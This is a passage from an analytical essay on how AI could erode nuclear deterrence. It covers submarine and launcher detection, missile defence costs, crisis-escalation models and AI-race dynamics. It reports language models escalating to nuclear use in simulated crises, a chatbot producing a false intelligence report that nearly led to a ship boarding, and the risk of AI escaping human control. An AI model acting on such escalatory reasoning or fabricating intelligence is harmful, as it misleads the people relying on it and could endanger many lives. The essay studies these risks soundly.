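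The attacker may also be able to learn in advance which case it is in. It could test the sensor on its own submarines, then track the rival's for a year and check whether they returned to port when and where it expected. Satellites can do this without interfering with the submarines, whereas an attacker planning to disable a command network can't rehearse in this way. If the tracking kept succeeding, the attacker's doubt might shrink from 10 per cent to 1 or 2, and the rival might not know that its submarines were visible. This is the most dangerous possibility in Pimpale's case, and a figure like 66 per cent doesn't show it.

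A weakness shared by all submarines can also have a single remedy. If the sensor depends on wakes, every captain can slow down or dive deeper as soon as the navy finds out about it, so the attacker's advantage would last only while the sensor stayed secret.

Weather is a simpler example of the same problem. Laser satellites need clear skies, and Pimpale notes that an attacker can wait for a good day. If four submarines are in different oceans and each has clear sky above it 40 per cent of the time, all four are visible on about one day in 39. For eight submarines, it is about one day in four years. China's submarines mostly share the same few seas, and so much of the same weather. An attacker therefore wouldn't have to wait nearly as long to see them all, although some of those seas are often cloudy.

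### Trucks, nets and tunnels

Mobile launchers are much easier to find, and the basic technology doesn't need AI. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and even commercial ones can now pick out a moving truck. Pimpale says they pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time. More satellites would close the gap between passes. The United States plans to begin launching a constellation in 2028 to track moving vehicles, and China is working on something similar.

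AI would mainly help by analyzing the many images that human analysts don't have time to review. Armies have published many pictures of their launchers, which developers can use to train software to recognize them. An attacker also doesn't need to know a launcher's exact position. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so software that shrinks this area reduces the number of warheads needed.

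Recent wars give a rough idea of how much better militaries have become at finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. In 1991 American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's own survey afterwards couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any. In June 2025 Israel's military claimed to have put about half of Iran's missile launchers out of action in twelve days. In 2026 Maven helped to hit far more Iranian targets in a single day, but these included targets of every kind, and buildings are far easier to track than trucks. Israel also had two advantages in 2025, because its aircraft could fly over Iran almost at will and Iranian crews gave away their positions by firing. A state planning a disarming strike on China would have neither advantage, and if it destroyed half of China's 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, 66 would be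 left.

The hider's best responses are cheap. A metal mesh over a road blocks radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps microwaves in, and a layer of cloth blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a state could cover a few hundred miles of remote road within months. An attacker might respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust fumes seeping through the mesh. The hider would then have to seal and ventilate the tunnels or switch to electric launchers, which would cost much more. Its mobile force would then be an expensive set of fixed tunnels, like the schemes the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile. Pimpale counts this as a partial success for the attacker, but he also expects many launchers to survive in such tunnels, and the surviving launchers would deter an attack.

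Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that measures like these don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said the hider only needs it to remain hard for AI to see through "chicken wire over a highway".

### Silos and ten-minute missiles

An attacker doesn't have to search for missile silos, because their locations are known. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, give the sizes of China's three large fields as 110, 120 and 90 silos. To destroy the missiles in them, an attacker needs accurate weapons that arrive before the missiles are launched.

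AI could well improve missile accuracy, since much of the work is software. According to Pimpale, a missile that typically lands within 50 metres of its target could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. A smaller explosion would throw up far less radioactive dust. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people, where earlier studies of attacks on silos predicted millions of deaths from fallout. He thinks an attacker might meet the sixth requirement, the taboo, in this way. That seems optimistic, because the taboo applies to any use of nuclear weapons, however few people it kills, and a president would still have to order hundreds of nuclear explosions in a country that had not attacked.

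AI can do little to shorten a missile's flight time. Pimpale suggests firing on a low trajectory from submarines near the coast, so that missiles cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. China's satellites reportedly alert a command centre within four minutes of a launch, which would leave China's leaders about six minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch their own missiles. However, the silo field near Hami, in western China, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from even the nearest coast, which is on a shallow and closely watched sea, so the attacker would probably have to fire from farther away.

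China also has 320 silos, but only just over 100 held missiles when the Pentagon counted them. An attacker that can't tell which are loaded has to hit them all, which takes 640 warheads at two per silo.

### Golden Dome

Missile defence makes the rest of Pimpale's plan workable because it lets the attacker miss a few weapons. The current American system would not be enough. If it fired four of its 44 interceptors at each warhead, it could engage only 11 warheads, and there would still be about a 37 per cent chance that at least one of them got through.

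In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to include orbital interceptors that ram a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. In September 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start. According to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to link existing systems by 2028 to protect against a surprise attack on the leadership or an attack by a "rogue nation". Newer technologies, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

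Golden Dome's funding is in doubt. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for 2027, but in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve it. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without the additional funding.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and that interceptors in orbit would make up about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains that the system would include 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. Each satellite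 would need replacing after five years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports the CBO's finding that the system still could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

So many satellites are needed because they keep moving, and at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. The Cipher Brief quotes the analyst Todd Harrison's estimate that it takes about 950 interceptors in orbit to keep one within range of a single launch, and about 9,500 to stop ten missiles fired together. This turns the cost-exchange ratio against the defender. At $100,000 each, 950 interceptors cost $95 million before launch costs, and the rival can offset them by adding one $1 million missile in the same place. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, but usually less than $95 million.

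Lair and colleagues calculated that the United States would need about 27,000 interceptors to cover the 110 silos near Hami, assuming a fairly slow interceptor and 30 seconds to detect a launch and respond. At $1.3 million per interceptor, which they regard as a best case, the system would cost $118 billion at first and $24 billion a year after that. Launching the interceptors accounts for about 70 per cent of the initial cost, so cutting their price to Pimpale's $100,000 would reduce that cost by only about 28 per cent. If launch costs also fell from about $4,200 a kilogram to the $100 he hopes for from SpaceX's Starship, the initial cost would be less than $5 billion. His case for orbital defence therefore depends on cheap rockets at least as much as on AI.

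The speed of the missile matters even more than the speed of the response:

| Time to detect and respond | How long the missile's engines burn | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 190 seconds | 33,000 |
| 30 seconds | 190 seconds | 27,000 |
| 15 seconds | 190 seconds | 23,000 |
| 30 seconds | 100 seconds | about 130,000 |

The first three rows come from Lair and colleagues, and the last applies their method to a faster-burning missile. AI could plausibly cut the response time from 30 seconds to 15, which would reduce the number of interceptors needed by about a sixth but leave people almost no time to decide. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds with only a 5 per cent increase in weight. China would need years to build these new missiles, but they would multiply the number of interceptors needed by almost five.

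Pimpale would reply that a defence doesn't have to stop 110 missiles if most of them have already been destroyed, which is his best point about missile defence. If one Chinese submarine survived and fired all 12 of its missiles, Harrison's figure implies a constellation of about 11,400 interceptors. Fewer might be enough, because a submarine fires only about one missile a minute and fresh interceptors would keep moving into range. Building and launching 11,400 would cost about $2.3 billion at Pimpale's prices, or $250 billion at the CBO's $22 million each. The United States could easily afford the first sum, but the second would take a huge national effort. Nobody has yet flown an interceptor for Golden Dome, so there is little evidence for a price near Pimpale's.

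An orbital defence is also easy to see and fairly easy to attack. Russia and China have tested missiles that destroy satellites, and a state could shoot down enough satellites to open a gap just before launching its missiles through it. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that even a perfect shield against missiles leaves other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a state could smuggle bombs into its rival's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in 2025 and used them to attack parked bombers.

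### Deception

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may add to the fog of war instead of clearing it. He thinks people who expect AI to expose hidden forces have overlooked how it can help the side that hides. A searcher has to infer what is there from sensor data. The hider controls much of what the sensors pick up, and no amount of intelligence lets the searcher recover information that they never collected.

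Suppose China sends out its 132 intercontinental launchers with ten decoys for each, and the attacker's software recognizes 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the decoys for launchers. The attacker then has about 197 targets, including all but one or two of the launchers, and the 1,320 decoys have added only 66. If better decoys fool the software half the time, the attacker has about 790 targets. Striking them all would take many more warheads, but a state with 3,700 could still do it.

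China would do better to make real launchers look like something else. If one in ten passes for a decoy or an ordinary lorry, the attacker misses 13 of them and may not know it. These errors are also likely to be correlated, because a disguise that works against the software once will probably work again. A single flaw in the software could therefore save a large part of the force, though a breakthrough in sensing could expose every launcher.

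Cheap disguises have already confused image-recognition software. During the war in Ukraine, Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize the aircraft. Developers can retrain a model on pictures of bombers with tyres, but only if they know about the disguise, and a state could save its best disguises for a war.

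Deception doesn't always work, even without AI on the other side. Lair and colleagues describe a North Korean missile base disguised as a golf course, which researchers discovered in March 2025. They also suggest that China could exploit fast, automated defences by regularly launching cheap research rockets with engines that look like a DF-31's to an infrared sensor. The constellation would use up its interceptors on them. Winter-Levy similarly points out that a state that knows its rival is watching its missile tests can stage them so that the rival trains its software on misleading data.

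AI should make such deception easier and more convincing. It could plan the movements of hundreds of decoys to look like real patrols, or generate radio traffic to match. At sea, a decoy could play the sounds of a particular submarine and change them as it appeared to turn or slow down. The hider can test its disguises against commercial satellite images and the best software it can obtain, but not against the attacker's secret models. If those are far better, a disguise may fail without the hider finding out. Geist's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will expose hidden forces, but a state far behind in AI may still be unable to hide its forces.

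### Whether the speed of research is the crux

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive because a state only has to leave its rival unsure whether it has found all the state's nuclear forces, not make them impossible to find. Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would accept without question an AI's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that states will have time to respond to each other's advances, and Lalwani said a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus".

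In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that kind of speed. In the scenario described earlier, research on undersea sensing goes ten times faster and far outpaces submarines built to last for decades. They write that nobody is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade". They use the scenario to show what is at stake and don't predict when, or whether, it will happen.

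Research on submarine detection may be hard to speed up that much, because some of the work has to be done at sea. If sea trials and construction take 40 per cent of the time, and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the whole programme goes only about 2.5 times faster. For a tenfold gain, the part that AI can't speed up has to take no more than about 9 per cent of the time. Simulations could replace some trials, but researchers need measurements from the real ocean to check the simulations. Pimpale accepts that experiments would become the bottleneck at some point.

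A century of research might also turn up no practical way to find a slow, deep submarine under ice, in which case it wouldn't matter how quickly the research was done. If there is a way, speed matters a great deal because submarines take so long to replace. Pimpale expects building new ones to take five to seven years even with very advanced AI, compared with two to four for a surveillance network. If both sides started at the same time, the existing submarines could be exposed for one to five years. Their crews could shorten this by changing where and how they patrol, but only if the navy knew what the new sensors could detect.

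The best defences for land-based launchers are already available. A state can put mesh over a road or park a launcher in a tunnel without new research, and faster than anyone can launch a constellation of satellites. Research speed is therefore decisive mainly for submarines, and only if a detectable signal exists. For other forces, it matters more whether the state notices the danger in time and is willing to pay for countermeasures.

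A breakthrough in detecting submarines would endanger some states much more than others. China would still have launchers in tunnels and hundreds of silos. Britain has only submarines, and usually just one is at sea. It carries a letter from the prime minister with orders in case the government is destroyed, so an attacker couldn't count on preventing retaliation by killing Britain's leaders. But an attacker that could find that submarine wouldn't have to search for the others, because they would be in port.

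## What relative advantage does to crises

A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack may act on that doubt long before anyone can find its submarines. AI could therefore make crises more dangerous even if a disarming strike remains extremely hard. Leaders in a crisis have days, hours or minutes to decide, and must rely on what they believe about the other side's forces and intentions.

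### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants a shooting, and the burglar would happily leave. But each might shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up at war this way, with each player's fear adding to the other's through a "multiplier" effect.

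Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked out how sure of an attack a state would have to be before striking first made sense. The method in Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, is to compare the value of waiting with the value of striking. Let q be the chance, as the state sees it, that its rival will attack. Let P be the value it puts on peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. Waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qS on average, so striking first looks better if

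q > (P − F) / (P − S).

Ellsberg called the value on the right the "critical risk". It is the level of suspicion above which the state would rather attack than wait.

| The state's situation | P | F | S | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first strike would prevent most retaliation | 0 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| The same, but it is losing a conventional war | −10 | −20 | −100 | 11% |
| Its rival is sure to retaliate | 0 | −90 | −100 | 90% |
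| The same, but it is losing a conventional war | −10 | −90 | −100 | 89% |
| Its rival is sure to retaliate, and it expects to lose its own deterrent | −60 | −90 | −100 | 75% |
| The same, but it thinks losing its deterrent would be even worse | −80 | −90 | −100 | 50% |

The numbers are illustrative. Assured retaliation raises the trigger from 20 to 90 per cent because it makes striking first almost as bad as being struck. It also means that losing a conventional war hardly affects the decision. If F were as bad as S, the state would gain nothing by attacking first, even if it were certain its rival was about to attack.

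In the last two rows, neither side's weapons have changed. The state just believes that its rival's AI will soon be able to disarm it, and that peace will then mean doing as it is told. If it thinks this would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war, its trigger falls from 90 to 50 per cent, even if the belief is completely wrong. The effect is worse for a state that could strike first and escape most retaliation. With F at −20, it would do best to attack once P fell below −20, even if it were certain that its rival never would. (Attacking a rising rival's AI programme in peacetime is a related temptation, but it belongs to the arms race.)

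To illustrate the multiplier, suppose each of two governments sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Each would also attack out of fear if it thought the chance of being attacked was above a certain level, its trigger. Neither knows the other's trigger, but each thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 55 per cent. There is then a one-in-ten chance that the other's trigger is below 10 per cent, which raises the total chance of attack to 19 per cent. The other government can do the same sum, and more of the possible triggers are below 19 per cent, so the chance rises to 35 per cent, then 64, then 100. If the possible triggers ran from 70 to 95 per cent instead, the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

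Real leaders don't reason through round after round like this, but they do watch each other's preparations, and an alert on one side can prompt an alert on the other.

### When only one side can disarm the other

Ellsberg suggested that this interaction matters most when both triggers are low, but a lead in AI might lower only one of them. Suppose the United States could destroy nearly all of China's forces and China could not do the same. The American trigger might be 20 per cent and the Chinese one still 90. China would have little reason to launch an all-out attack, because American submarines would survive to destroy it. The burglar example doesn't describe this situation well, because only one side has much to gain from striking first.

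China would still have reason to be afraid, because it could see that the American trigger was low. It might respond by preparing its weapons to launch faster, or by using one or two of them as a warning, which Acton considers much more likely than an all-out strike. The formula omits such limited strikes, so it probably understates the danger from the weaker side.

New weapons can also lower a rival's trigger by making war worse for it. Ellsberg's example was an American plan to strengthen deterrence by putting unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly affect what it suffered after striking first. But they would make an American first strike considerably more damaging. If they moved the Soviet F from −60 to −62 and S from −100 to −150, the Soviet trigger would fall from 60 to 41 per cent.

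Satellites that track Chinese launchers could have the same effect. They would be most useful in an American first strike, and if China attacked first, it could begin by shooting many of them down. Ellsberg recommended replacing vulnerable weapons with ones that can survive an attack but add little to a first strike, such as submarines and mobile missiles.

### Judging a rival's AI

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites helped show that it had only a few. The "missile gap" was a costly mistake, but counting launchers eventually corrected it.

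Nothing comparable exists for AI. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described people in the Trump administration who feared losing the "roughly six-month lead they believe the United States maintains". Even if six months is right, it describes a lead in models. A Chinese general needs to know how many of China's launchers the United States could find now, and a six-month lead in models might allow it to find two more or all of them.

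Secrecy makes the guess harder. When the American government warned in December that AI had weakened some of the codes in use, outside cryptographers tried to infer which ones from the wording of an advisory. Foreign intelligence services may have had little more information. The leading state also can't easily reassure others, because a government that has no way to find submarines can't prove that it has none. It may not even want to reassure them, since a reputation for seeing everything is useful.

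Uncertainty about an untested system can make the leader more cautious. Suppose an American president thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an AI-guided strike would work, with F at −20, and a 30 per cent chance that it would fail, with F at −90. The average is −41, so the trigger rises from 20 to 41 per cent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case for continued deterrence relies on this kind of doubt.

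But the same uncertainty makes the weaker state more nervous, because it has to consider that the president might be sure the system will work. The most dangerous combination is a leader who trusts the system too much and a rival who fears the worst about it. Intelligence agencies and contractors could easily encourage both mistakes, since the people who built the system have reasons to praise it and the people guarding the other side's launchers have reasons to assume it works.

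### Launch on warning

A state that fears an attack on its missile silos can plan to launch the missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. The plan is meant to deter the attacker by lowering its F from −20 towards −90. But if the state launches on a false alarm, it starts the war itself.

*The strategy of conflict* points out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Spending more can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, a launch rule that misses fewer planes will usually lead to more launches in response to seagulls.

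How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on what was happening before it sounded. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 200.

| Chance of a real attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One in a million (peacetime) | 0.02% |
| One in 1,000 (crisis) | 17% |
| One in 100 (severe crisis) | 67% |

A state with a 20 per cent trigger would ignore the alarm in peacetime, only just ignore it in an ordinary crisis, and launch in a severe one, while a state with a 90 per cent trigger would wait in all three cases. Ellsberg similarly warned that if American forces were very vulnerable, the Soviet Union might rationally attack in response to the kind of ambiguous signal that any warning system occasionally produces.

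In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would surely have involved more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently caused the error. Petrov had several minutes to think, and he used knowledge about American strategy that was not in the sensor data. If China's leaders had six minutes for the whole decision, an officer in Petrov's position might have much less time than he did.

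### Dispersal and delegation

A state can also send its mobile launchers into the countryside and its submarines to sea. This is a sensible response to a rival that can hit bases but can't search forests or oceans. But dispersal takes time, is hard to hide, and is also what a state would do before attacking. If dispersal takes three days and the attacker thinks it can succeed only against a force still in its garrisons, the attacker has three days to decide whether to strike. This is a particular problem for China if, as Kristensen and Korda believe, it stores most of its warheads away from their launchers. Keeping more of the force dispersed all the time would avoid the rush, but it would cost more and create more chances for accidents.

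Delegating the authority to launch, as Eisenhower did, lets small risks add up. If 20 commanders each had a 0.5 per cent chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one did.

The risk is highest when a commander is cut off and under attack. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. Its captain had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, he wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. The Americans didn't know the submarine carried a nuclear weapon. An AI that hunted submarines more effectively would put more captains in this position.

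Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for forces that don't have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". All these responses protect the weaker state's ability to retaliate, but launching on warning and delegating authority also make its forces more likely to go off this way.

### Perimeter

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. The system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level officer operating the system. That officer would still make the final decision, though probably in a bunker, with no superiors to consult and strong evidence that the country had been destroyed.

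Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm. Leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether warheads landed, because killing them would no longer prevent retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later gave this as a reason for having it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter American leaders, who might have found a first strike more tempting than they should have.

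The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. AI could make such a system better at recognizing an attack, but there is no record of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test it. Its designers would have to rely on simulations, whose errors might go unnoticed until the system fired.

### The threat that a machine will carry out

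Automation could also help a state make threats. A nuclear threat against another nuclear state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, which makes the threat more believable. Suppose Britain would accept a 10 per cent risk of nuclear attack to defend an ally. It would send troops if it saw a 5 per cent chance that the enemy's president would order a launch, but not if the enemy had already set a computer to launch and Britain put the chance at about 40 per cent.

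Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people react this way in three survey experiments, two with the British public and one with British Members of Parliament (MPs). Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend, and had threatened countries that came to its aid. The threat was ambiguous in some versions, while in others President Putin made an explicit nuclear threat, with either the usual human control over launch or an automated system. The researchers then compared how credible respondents found the threat and how willing they were to back down.

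In both public samples, a majority believed that Putin would carry out the explicit threat if NATO crossed his red line, and automation made the threat significantly more credible. The MPs found explicit threats more credible and effective than ambiguous ones. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that they also found automated threats more effective than non-automated ones, but not significantly more credible. This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making threats more credible. The paper concludes from this result that the incentive to automate may be "somewhat limited", since MPs have more influence over foreign policy than the public.

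The House of Commons has only 650 members, so any survey of MPs will be fairly small and could miss a real difference. The bigger problem is that respondents had to imagine an automated system that Russia really would leave switched on. In a real crisis, British officials would ask how anyone knew that the system worked and whether Putin kept a way to turn it off. If he did, the threat would be only a little more credible than an ordinary one, but if he didn't, a sensor fault could destroy Russia, which is a good reason for him not to build such a system.

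### Language models in simulated crises

An AI adviser could affect a crisis even if it had no authority to launch weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

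On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would do, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. Nuclear-level moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

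At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear-level move, its opponent de-escalated in only a quarter of the cases Payne could observe. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice after accidents worsened moves that were already extreme. Payne makes clear in the main text that GPT-5.2 did not choose it, although he writes in some of the notes that it did.

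GPT-5.2 was more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In open-ended games against other models, it usually held back and lost all four. When the scenario set a time limit, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. This resembles the rows of the first table in which peace gets worse. A player that expects to lose when time runs out has less to gain from waiting, like a state that expects its deterrent to stop working.

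The difference is suggestive but far from conclusive. If deadlines had no effect, results at least this lopsided would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Payne also points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain the difference. Every game about a shift in power contained reasoning about a closing window of opportunity, but this evidence is weaker still because the prompt had told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again.

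The rules matter even more, because they made advantage relative by design. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player could win by launching first and neither side had a secure second strike. The simulation shows how these models play under those rules, so it can't show that they would ignore a deterrent floor if they had one.

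Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All three models he tested are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. More usefully, he warns that a model which seems restrained in one test can behave very differently when the framing changes, so a defence ministry could easily misjudge a model it had bought.

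### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

A real mistake this year came from a much more ordinary use of AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

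According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, which made the mistake look as if it had gone through normal checks. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

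CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is hard to assess, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest. The operation also had little to do with nuclear command. But a boarding during a confrontation over Taiwan could have convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was preparing for war, which would raise their q.

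The incident is good evidence for Shanahan's worry that AI outside the nuclear system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. People made every decision, and the human check worked, though very late. There was time for it only because a ship takes hours to intercept. If the false report had been about missiles in flight, nobody would have had time to go back to the original intelligence. CNN also found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

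### Better warning

A second AI system with access to the original documents might also have caught such a mistake by noticing that they did not support the claim about the cargo. Faster analysis could also give leaders more of their few minutes to think. The State Department asked CNA, an American research organization, to study such benefits along with the risks. In the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) judged it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI.

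Better intelligence could calm a crisis before any alarm sounds. If China could see that American bombers were on routine exercises and that no unusual number of submarines had left port, it could lower its estimate of q. In the multiplier example, the first suspicion would then be too small to set off the others, so the process would not start.

Better warning helps a state less when its forces are vulnerable. In the ordinary crisis described above, an alarm had a 17 per cent chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, so that they occurred on one day in 2,000, that chance would rise to 66 per cent. A state with vulnerable forces and a 20 per cent trigger, which used to ignore its alarms, would now act on them, including the remaining false ones. A state whose forces can survive an attack, with a 90 per cent trigger, would wait in either case and would face far fewer false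 alarms. A state with vulnerable forces therefore also needs a second, independent way to check each alarm.

### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make such decisions. Neither statement is legally binding, and outsiders can't inspect the software that would show whether a state is keeping its word.

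A better reason to expect leaders to comply is that they dislike giving power away. A ruler who worries about disloyal generals has little reason to trust a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission. But automation is most attractive to a ruler who expects to be killed in the first minutes of an attack. A rival's lead in AI could encourage that fear, which might then outweigh the ruler's reluctance.

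The pledges also allow AI a substantial role. Perimeter would arguably have met them, since an officer had to make the final decision. A president would arguably meet them too by approving a launch within six minutes because software had assessed the attack as real and recommended a response. A promise to wait for independent confirmation would prevent more mistakes, but a state can safely make it only if enough of its forces would survive the delay.

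## What relative advantage does to arms racing and arms control

If a state needs only a threshold number of weapons, we would expect it to stop building once it has them and start again if the threshold rises. China's behaviour fits this pattern. From the 1980s until the late 2010s, it kept roughly 200 to 250 warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each had thousands. Chinese leaders apparently thought that a few surviving warheads would be enough. When China began to expand its force, many analysts pointed to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, which threatened to leave it with too few survivors.

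A purely relative contest gives a state no reason to stop building. Suppose two states start with 100 drones each and take turns building, with each turn ending when the builder has 10 per cent more than the other. After ten turns the larger force has 259 drones, and neither state is safer than before. If each needed 150 drones whatever the other had, both would stop at 150.

In practice, the difference between relative and threshold-based advantage is less clear. The superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than any plausible threshold required, and Hirshleifer showed that in some relative contests both sides do best by spending nothing. But an AI race carries a risk that a battleship race didn't, because a state can go faster by skipping safety work, and if its AI then escapes human control, its rival suffers too.

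### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

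Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en).

Every team takes full precautions if the spread in the teams' abilities (μ) is at least the level of enmity (e) times the number of teams (n). More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A wider spread in abilities means more safety, because cutting corners then seldom changes which team wins.

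The formulas for the three information cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. If everyone knows the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead allows more care. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

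This challenges the hope that openness will calm an AI race, but the teams in the model can't use openness for its usual purposes, which are to make agreements, check each other's precautions and slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, which would reduce e, and merging rival projects, which would reduce n.

### The suicide region

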